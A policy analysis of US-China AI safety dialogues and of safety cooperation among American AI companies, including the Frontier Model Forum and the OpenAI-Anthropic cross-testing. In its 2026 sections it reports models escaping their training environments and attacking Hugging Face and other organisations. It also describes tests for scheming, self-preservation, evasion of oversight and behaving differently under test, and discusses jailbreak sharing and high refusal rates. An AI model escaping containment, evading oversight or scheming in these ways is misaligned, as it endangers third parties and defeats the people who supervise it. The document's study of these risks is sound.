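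Contact of this kind seems to have had some influence inside China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that international forums had helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern there, though it ranked below economic growth. After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, a group of internationally connected Chinese experts created a Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, to take part in global discussions of the most advanced systems. The forums included large public events, such as the British AI summit of November 2023, so private meetings deserve only part of the credit. A new institution is also easier to observe than a change in how a company trains its models.

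### OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere in Geneva

Most participants in these dialogues were academics and former officials. But in July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings. The *Financial Times* first reported them in January 2024.

The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of the largest Chinese developers, did not take part, and Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024). The North American companies were therefore talking mainly to people who could not change how Chinese companies built their models. There may have been exceptions,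 because some state-backed institutions train advanced models themselves. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives the example of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, though the academy is not known to have sent anyone to Geneva.

Accounts of the *Financial Times* story differ on how closely governments were involved. Firstpost reports that the White House and British and Chinese officials supported the meetings, while Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports only that the organisers briefed them beforehand. A company could reasonably expect its message to reach Beijing if officials supported the meetings, but would have much less reason to expect this if they had only been briefed.

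The meetings had few known results. Participants discussed technical cooperation and policy proposals, and planned further sessions on making AI systems respect laws and social norms. Firstpost also reports that the talks contributed to a UN Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023 and to the British summit that November. The Security Council met on 18 July, the same month as the first Geneva session, so any contribution must have been rushed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment, and none is known to have changed its practice because of the talks.

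### Did unofficial talks produce the nuclear agreement?

When Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. Shanahan says in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the unofficial level. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American delegation in the Brookings dialogue, made a weaker claim in the webinar, saying that the participants had agreed on the principle and were proud that the presidents later endorsed it.

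The order of events partly supports both men. Brookings reported the experts' common understanding before the official talks of May 2024 and at least six months before the Lima meeting. But the US government had already adopted the principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop". Diplomats had also been circulating it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

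| Date | Event | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | Unofficial dialogues take up military AI | The experts had years to discuss the subject |
| 2022 | The United States adopts the principle as its own policy | Washington did not need the dialogues to supply the idea |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold official AI talks | Officials take over part of the work |
| Early 2024 | Brookings reports that the experts agree on human control | The unofficial agreement came before the official one |
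| June 2024 | An American official says China may be willing to discuss AI in nuclear command | Beijing had not yet agreed |
| November 2024 | The presidents endorse the principle in Lima | |

Sullivan credits official diplomacy. He writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate because China distrusts American proposals for reducing risk and did not want to be seen breaking with Russia. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* also traces the agreement to the official talks of May 2024. Shanahan, Kahl and Sullivan each emphasise the process they took part in, so none is a neutral witness.

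Without the unofficial dialogues, Washington would still have had the idea and a reason to propose it. The dialogues could have helped in Beijing by making the principle familiar to experts who advise the Chinese government. The Americans could also have learned from them that China was more likely to accept this request than others. In November 2023, before the presidents met at Woodside, California, experts told Breaking Defense that nuclear command could be a key point of agreement (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). The following June, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said that China was reluctant to discuss limits on its arsenal but might talk about AI, according to The Washington Times (2024). The evidence does not include a Chinese document or a statement by a Chinese official that connects the decision to an unofficial meeting.

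"Only possible" is therefore too strong, but the dialogues may have mattered more than their share of the work suggests, because Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. If years of expert discussion saved the negotiators even three months, the two presidents might not have reached an agreement without it.

The agreement has had little visible effect on either country's forces. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the computers that inform it. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data and warns a president that 200 missiles will arrive in ten minutes. The president still decides, but depends on the system for nearly every relevant fact. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines. The countries would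 also need some form of verification, which Sullivan expects to be harder than in nuclear arms control because inspectors can count warheads but not algorithms.

A participant in the same unnamed former official's dialogue credited unofficial talks with another success, telling DefenseScoop that without them AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the Woodside summit, because officials needed to feel comfortable recommending the subject to their leaders. This claim is less persuasive because the two presidents had plenty of other reasons to discuss AI. ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, Biden had just signed a sweeping executive order on AI, and China had attended the British summit two weeks before.

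### Military contacts and a borrowed channel

Sarah Beran's account of how the US and Chinese militaries resumed contacts is better supported. China cut off these contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beran, at the time the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that the administration used unofficial dialogues to float ideas about what renewed talks should cover and how senior the participants should be. "And then we took it back into the formal channels and negotiated," she said. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to resume the contacts.

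Beran was using the dialogues as a government official at the time and describes a specific step that another official could confirm or deny, whereas Shanahan describes years of general influence. Beran has some stake in the question as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several such dialogues, but the account is modest and plausible.

It also describes officials using a private meeting to test their own ideas, which is different from policy transfer. John Major's government had similarly used intermediaries to sound out the Irish Republican Army. An embassy could have delivered the ideas, but Washington would have found them harder to disown. Without the meeting, both governments might well have restored the contacts anyway, perhaps a little later.

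Restoring contact also doesn't guarantee that both sides will use it in an emergency. In February 2023, when many of the talks were suspended, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line. Kimmel writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

### Why the official talks of May 2024 achieved little

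The first official US-China meeting on AI risk took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Radio Free Asia reported in *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) that an American official had compared it beforehand to Cold War contacts with the Soviet Union. Harjani writes in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that mid-level officials attended and that both governments had set low expectations. The talks produced no significant results, though Sullivan says they identified areas that needed more work. Ryan Hass, of Brookings, later called the meeting "shambolic".

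Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme dangers in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from American export controls on the most advanced AI chips.

The official list of delegations slightly weakens the contrast. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names the Chinese ministries of science and technology and of industry and information technology, along with the Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies. The American side included the State Department as well as the White House and the Commerce Department. Some Chinese technical agencies evidently attended, though the list doesn't show whom they sent or who spoke.

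Hass blames poor preparation, since nobody had settled the agenda in advance. That is fair, but it does not fully explain the disagreement over chips. If China believed that safety measures mainly protected China, it would have a reason to adopt them with or without the chips. By asking for chips in return, its negotiators treated safety as a favour to the Americans, or at least found it useful to pretend it was one. American officials saw the chip controls as a way to keep their lead and had no intention of trading them for promises they could not check.

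Participants in the unofficial dialogues had spent years defining terms and narrowing disagreements, but their work seems to have been of limited use to the officials in Geneva. Shortly before the official talks began, Brookings publicly suggested topics for them, including military uses and threats to infrastructure. The suggestions were sensible, but experts outside government could not decide what Beijing would want in return.

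### From Beijing to Shenzhen in 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called at Davos for the official dialogue to resume. At a Munich conference in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks, which gave both governments a more concrete danger to worry about.

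After Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists. He said talks could start in four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

A series of accidents that summer made the subject more urgent and left developers in both countries with the same problem. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of their training environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three other organisations. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also acted outside the limits of their safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*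 (2026).

Relations between the two countries were getting worse. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three American government agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers. China called the charge groundless. The dispute presumably made American companies more reluctant to share access to their models, because a Chinese laboratory that tests a model for dangerous behaviour also collects answers it could use for distillation.

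On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for slower development but warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. American companies pressed for a global agreement to slow down, and NPR reported that the idea was poorly received in China. A country slightly behind might understandably suspect the leader's motives for proposing that everyone slow down.

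Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry later described the two sides' first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, and by 26 September the governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

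American experts Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Kyle Chan, of Brookings, had modest hopes for the November round. They wanted it to establish a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But two days before the presidents met again, the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

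Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence but had not defined it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the United States had tightened its export restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, which would go well beyond the Lima statement, but no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither government appears to have announced that the separate November round took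 place.

### Whether anyone would believe an alert

Sun Chenghao argues that the incident channel could work without strategic trust, because both countries are vulnerable to the same accidents. For example, an escaped model might attack a foreign power grid, and the victim might mistake the attack for an act of war. A quick warning could prevent that mistake if the victim believed it.

The warning would have to overcome the problem that the role-players with the faulty weapon discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American official sees an attack from Chinese servers and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is deliberate. Beijing then reports that a model has escaped. If Beijing would make that report after 95 per cent of accidents and 80 per cent of deliberate attacks, the official should lower the estimate only to 66 per cent.

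Suppose Beijing also sends instructions that stop the model, and that it would do so after 90 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. The chance of a deliberate attack then falls to 34 per cent. The official can use the instructions without trusting Beijing, because American engineers can see whether they work. A useful channel would therefore need engineers at both ends and a way to get facts quickly from the company whose model escaped. Harjani told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked private-sector involvement. That would be a serious gap, because the companies will usually know about an accident before their governments do.

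Earlier crisis lines have a poor record. The call about the balloon went unanswered, and in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In both cases the two governments had a way to communicate, but China chose not to use it.

### Looking for a shared safety method

There is no public record of an American or Chinese developer adopting a safety method that it learned from a developer in the other country through these dialogues. Participants mention glossaries, principles and draft standards. A transfer may have gone unreported, and a company might not want to admit that it had learned from a rival. But participants have been eager to describe other successes, so they would probably have at least hinted at a transfer if one had occurred.

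Singer mentions that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. The similarity is encouraging because it suggests that experts in both countries can find the same dangers, but it doesn't show that one laboratory learned from the other in private. American developers publish a good deal about their testing, and a competent Chinese team could have read it or worked out the tests independently.

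The closest thing to a shared method came from a public project. In September 2024 Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in developing security standards for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, under the World Digital Technology Academy in Geneva. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* reports that the standards were meant to prevent data leaks and tampering with models. Two of the Chinese developers missing from the private Geneva meetings worked openly with American competitors on this project. A published standard is easy to share, but its publication doesn't prove that any company changed its practice.

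A better opportunity may have arisen since the accidents of 2026. Sheehan suggests that the two countries share methods for building sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models, and for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. A recipient could try a sandbox design on its own model and see whether the model escaped. An American company might gain by sharing a design even if it got nothing back, because a Chinese model that escapes can attack American computers, and knowing how to contain a model does little to make it more capable. The company could also publish the design, unless it revealed how a model might escape.

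Other methods are riskier to discuss. Singer thinks neither side should explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive information, or share the specialised biological knowledge it puts into them. American nuclear scientists faced much the same problem in their laboratory exchange with China, which the Cox Report ended.

### Intelligence gathering and bargaining over chips

The former official in Shanahan's dialogue told DefenseScoop that every meeting probably includes somebody whose job is to collect information on the Americans. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that the information would travel faster in an intelligence report. Shanahan said that he understood the scepticism and went into every meeting aware of the risks.

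This answer works well if the information is an American view about accidental escalation, which Washington wants Beijing to hear, but less well when the participants know how to build advanced models. Guest and colleagues warn that an engineer discussing safety could accidentally reveal a technique for making models more powerful, which might speed up the race and enable more developers to build dangerous systems. They advise organisers to discourage technical specifics and keep to conceptual questions. That would reduce leaks but also exclude most of the know-how that a developer could use.

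Guest and colleagues also expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American participants do. Those ties make Beijing more likely to hear what was said, which can be an advantage, but they also limit what the Chinese participants can say in reply.

Americans also use dialogue to collect information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who argued for official talks because they give Washington "visibility into where China is going". She added that without contact the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to be careful. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that unofficial talks show each side's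 views and likely reactions. That information can prevent a misunderstanding, but it can also help a rival plan its next move.

Sceptics also suspect that Beijing uses safety talks to stall or to bargain. As Kimmel describes their argument, long negotiations suit a country that wants to delay limits on its own conduct, and both governments may want to look responsible while doing nothing. The 2026 talks give the suspicion some support, because Bessent and He Lifeng were also negotiating tariffs, and officials who put safety and trade on the same agenda can easily exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

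There is little sign so far that China has obtained chips this way. American officials rejected the bargain in 2024, according to Singer, and tightened the restrictions shortly before the Shenzhen summit. Both China and the United States may still have improved their reputations by attending.

Kimmel's survey suggests that people who have negotiated with China expect less from official talks than people who take part in unofficial ones. He asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues or AI safety work to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The former officials may be too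 discouraged by old failures, but they have also seen more agreements fail after the meeting ended. The survey covered only 13 people, mostly Kimmel's contacts, which is too few to settle which group is right.

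## Private safety exchanges among American AI companies, 2023 to 2026

American AI companies have made arrangements with one another that go well beyond any they are known to have with Chinese developers. In 2025, six of them agreed to confidentially share information about dangerous flaws. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and in 2026 they joined Google in planning a standards body for the industry. The public record shows fairly well what the companies agreed to do, but contains much less evidence that any of them made a model safer because of something a competitor said in private.

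### How the Frontier Model Forum shares information

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, in July 2023. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum's members do not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Cohere or any Chinese developer. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, earlier helped start the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua.

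The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and its members' lawyers spent about a year working out what competitors could tell each other. In the meantime, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it briefed researchers on work that other members had published. One briefing covered jailbreaks that Anthropic had found. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explain how to make a nerve agent. The briefings may have sped up repairs, but the researchers could also have read the publications.

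In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement that also lets them share unpublished information. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as signs that hackers are trying to steal a model, and "capabilities of concern". A member might report, for instance, that its new model can help someone make a biological weapon or can break into computer networks without human help.

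Only member companies may receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, safety tests and plans for handling an incident. These limits resemble the nuclear operators' rule against using shared information for commercial advantage, but such a rule is harder to apply to AI because safety improvements can also make a model easier to sell. A company may train its models on data made from what it has learned if the purpose is to close a known safety gap, and a model that resists jailbreaks is more attractive to customers such as banks. The Forum's account mentions no audit of how recipients use the information.

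Jailbreaks suit this kind of exchange well. A company that receives one can try it on its own model within minutes, so it doesn't have to trust the sender. A report about a dangerous capability is much harder to check, because the recipient may have no model as advanced as the sender's. It also reveals more, because competitors can use it to estimate how good the sender's unreleased model is. The agreement lets members share both, but they have more reason to share jailbreaks.

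### What the Forum has published about results

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop test data and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. By May it had reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" without naming any.

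The claim is plausible, because six companies that exchanged jailbreaks for a year would probably have blocked some of them. But it comes from an organisation funded by its members, and outsiders can't check it. Confidentiality explains why the Forum can't publish the jailbreaks, but not why it hasn't published totals. Suppose members had shared 300 jailbreaks, 90 had worked on another member's model, and the companies had blocked 80 of those within a month. Publishing these figures would show whether the channel was useful, without embarrassing anyone or helping an attacker.

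According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini models had entered three real companies' systems during a security test in May. In another accident, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Forum's sharing agreement covers models that act on their own, so a prompt warning from Google might have led OpenAI to tighten its tests. It is not publicly known when Google noticed the problem or whether it told the other members. If it knew in May and said nothing, the channel failed in the sort of case its members designed it for.

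A web commentary titled *Frontier Model Forum* relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange methods for detecting Chinese distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told a House subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, which is a real safety concern. But the companies would want to stop distillation even if it were safe, because it lets competitors sell a similar product more cheaply. Their cooperation on it is therefore weak evidence that they would help each other when only safety was at stake.

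The Forum also wants to keep its private channel separate from official reporting. In its May brief, it argues that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to legal reporting requirements, and that near misses and other minor events generally belong in voluntary channels. American nuclear operators made a similar, reasonable case for confidentiality. But a regulator who sees only serious incidents may miss the series of small ones that came before. The Forum says it is exploring ways to share some information with governments, and it plans a trial with AI companies outside its membership.

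### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that its filters would not block the other's test questions. Both published their results on 27 August.

| | OpenAI tests Anthropic's models | Anthropic tests OpenAI's models |
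|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false answers, scheming | Flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation, undermining of oversight |
| Better results | The models were good at putting the developer's rules ahead of a user's | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better |
| Worse results | They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse |

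The 70 per cent figure needs interpretation, because a model that refuses to answer can't give a false answer. In an invented example, one model refuses 70 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of the other 30 wrong, while a second refuses 10 and gets 40 of the other 90 wrong. The second gives four times as many wrong answers, but it also gives 50 correct answers to the first one's 20. In the actual test, OpenAI's reasoning models did refuse far less often and make more mistakes. The companies had evidently struck different balances between caution and usefulness, and the test could not show which was right.

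Both companies were willing to publish results favorable to their competitor, which makes the reports more credible than the Forum's summaries. An outside tester can also look for problems that a company's own tests don't measure, which the company may have missed after spending months improving its model's scores on those tests.

The evidence that the exercise changed anything is weaker. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5 on flattery, false answers and misuse, all of which the tests had covered. But it released GPT-5 about three weeks before the reports came out, and had known about the flattery since at least April, when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o for being too agreeable. The results may have confirmed priorities it already had. Neither company is known to have attributed a specific fix to the other's findings.

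Commercial rivalry continued alongside the tests. In early August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Separating safety evaluations from commercial use is sensible but hard to enforce, because a competitor can learn from the same answers both how safe a model is and how well it writes code.

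### The testing agreement that fell through

In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tried to make their testing of each other's models more formal, according to anonymous sources cited in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI and Anthropic in Talks to Stress-Test Each Other*, a short Chinese summary, reports that lawyers for both sides discussed a binding contract under which each company would look for flaws and dangers in the other's models. Each would get access to models already on sale but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

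The deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's AI reached the contract stage and was then "abandoned for unknown reasons". *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), published on an investors' website, quotes that phrase from a news programme's summary of The Information's reporting. The account of the deal's end is therefore third-hand and rests on unnamed sources. Still, it is consistent with The Information's headline, which described the companies only as nearing a deal.

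Ehsan suggests several reasons why a company might walk away. One is that a tester learns where a competitor's model is weak, but the contract reportedly covered only models that any paying customer could already question. The objection would be serious for unreleased models. Distillation, or copying a model using its answers, is a better reason to hesitate, because a promise to delete data is hard to verify. Even so, a company can count a tester's questions, and distillation usually takes far more answers than a safety test does.

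Legal liability is perhaps the most plausible reason. If OpenAI told Anthropic in writing that an Anthropic model was dangerous and Anthropic kept selling it, anyone the model later harmed could use the warning in court. Musk, who suggested a similar testing scheme in September, said "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan treats this as a reason for companies to avoid such tests. It could equally be a reason to want them, since fear of a lawsuit would make a company more likely to act on a competitor's warning. But a tester might raise 20 concerns of which 18 prove trivial, and the company would need a written reason for dismissing each of the 18.

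None of these explanations is fully convincing, because OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted much the same risks in 2025. The difference may be that the 2025 exercise was a single trial, whereas a binding contract obliges a company to keep taking part even when the results are inconvenient. Competition may also have intensified. The aerospace engineers von Hippel described stopped trading know-how when a large contract came up. Something similar may have happened here, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

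Limiting the tests to released models would also have made them less useful. A competitor who finds a flaw after release can help fix it but can't prevent the release. The accidents of 2026 happened during companies' internal testing, which the contract would not have covered.

### From private talks to a Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. Industry would pay most of the cost. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

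Google, OpenAI and Anthropic privately discussed creating an AI safety standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said they had been going on for several weeks.

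The companies at first wanted the government to take part. The fullest account, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation* (Li Jia, 2026), is in Chinese. It cites anonymous sources who say that the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order to create it. Li Jia attributes the plan's failure to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, while *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft won too little support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true, since Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

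The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that by late September the companies were planning to go ahead with the group without government oversight. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set rules for reporting accidents, support outside testing of models before release, and certify independent auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, which are often vague.

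| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hassabis proposed a testing body in July 2026 | Hassabis's published essay |
| The three companies were discussing a standards body | Anonymous sources, later confirmed by OpenAI |
| The White House drafted an order, then asked the companies to agree first | Anonymous sources |
| The Authority's name, functions and launch date | Anonymous sources |
| OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a testing contract and dropped it | Anonymous sources, at second or third hand |

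The plan left the hardest questions open. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members thought it had too few resources. The group also had not settled who could join. Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to face evaluation at first, though they might later if their models became capable enough.

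Stan adds that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers, which makes the comparison with FINRA rather generous. American law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency approves its rules. An Authority without such powers could publish excellent standards but could not punish a member that ignored them. It would resemble the early Responsible Care programme more than the nuclear operators' institute, whose members needed insurance and faced a regulator that could close a plant. AI companies might eventually face similar pressure from insurers or large customers, but the reported plan did not depend on it.

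The working group had discussed well-known candidates for its leading posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not approached everyone on its list. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. She would bring expertise and credibility, but METR investigates the same AI companies that had set up the body she would advise and would probably pay for it.

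A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public worry. The three companies already had the Forum, and in June Meserole had told Congress that building on existing channels would be faster than starting new institutions. However, the Forum circulates information and advice, while the Authority was meant to set standards and have auditors check compliance. The three companies might also find it easier to agree on a new body without Meta, which belongs to the Forum.

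The companies hoped to launch the Authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In late September 2026 it was still a plan, with no chief executive or settled membership rules, so it offered no evidence yet about safety.

### Whether safety cooperation needs an antitrust exemption

Lehane said in September that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Amodei disagreed, at least in part, and in the 12 September essay asked the government either to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In June, Meserole had asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation.

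In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data, according to Claims Journal. The sponsors say the ban on price-fixing would still apply. One anonymous source said the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. Congress nearly always passes that bill in some form, but often drops provisions first.

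Lehane and Amodei may have been thinking of different activities. Competition law treats a warning about a defect much more leniently than an agreement on what to sell or when. The table applies that distinction to what AI companies have done or discussed. It is a rough guide, since no court has ruled on these cases.

| Activity | Likely legal risk | Covered by the Banks-Schiff bill as reported? |
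|---|---|---|
| Warning competitors about a jailbreak | Low | Probably |
| Sharing signs of Chinese distillation | Low to moderate, since it may identify customers | Yes |
| Testing each other's released models | Moderate, if the results reveal product plans | Partly |
| Agreeing to delay new models | High | Apparently not |
| Agreeing not to do business with a developer that fails a standard | High | Apparently not |

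Lehane's view is convincing for the exchange of warnings, which the Forum had managed without an exemption since 2025, but much less so for an agreement to slow down. Amodei had called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Each company can lawfully slow down on its own, but fixing a common schedule would limit what they offer customers, and a safety motive would not excuse that. The bill, as reported, would protect information sharing, which already carries the least risk, and would do little for an agreed delay.

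A clear exemption could still be useful for ordinary warnings. A cautious lawyer may block a harmless conversation because misjudging the law could be very expensive, and a researcher who has found a serious flaw can't wait a month for legal advice. The exemption would have to be narrow, though, because the researchers who compare dangerous capabilities often know when their companies plan to release the models.

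Lehane cited airlines as a precedent for competitors helping each other with safety. It is a good precedent, but for a different arrangement from the one OpenAI was planning, because the Federal Aviation Administration belonged to the airlines' safety team and could make a measure compulsory. Having a government official present also makes it harder for competitors to move from discussing safety to discussing business. Amodei's suggestion that the government mediate is closer to the airline model than an unsupervised standards body would be.

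### The charge that incumbents are writing the rules

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, wrote in a blog post on 13 September that the dominant American laboratories were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected that a few companies would draft them, decide who else had a say and protect themselves in the process. He was not objecting to confidential safety talks as such, since Cohere had joined OpenAI and Anthropic at the private Geneva meetings of 2023.

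Safety rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. Suppose testing and auditing a new model costs $20 million. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $200 million would spend 10 per cent. Because anyone can download and alter open-source models, their developers could not meet a standard that requires a company to monitor every user, however carefully they had tested the models.

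OpenAI replies that cooperation on safety is better than the alternative and has plenty of precedent. Lehane also said that the company would support bipartisan legislation on catastrophic risks, "whatever we can get through". The reported history supports the companies' case, since they first sought a body with federal oversight and went ahead alone only after the White House plan had stalled. A company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would not usually do that. Also, if the Authority begins by evaluating only the most capable models, its founders will bear most of the burden at first.

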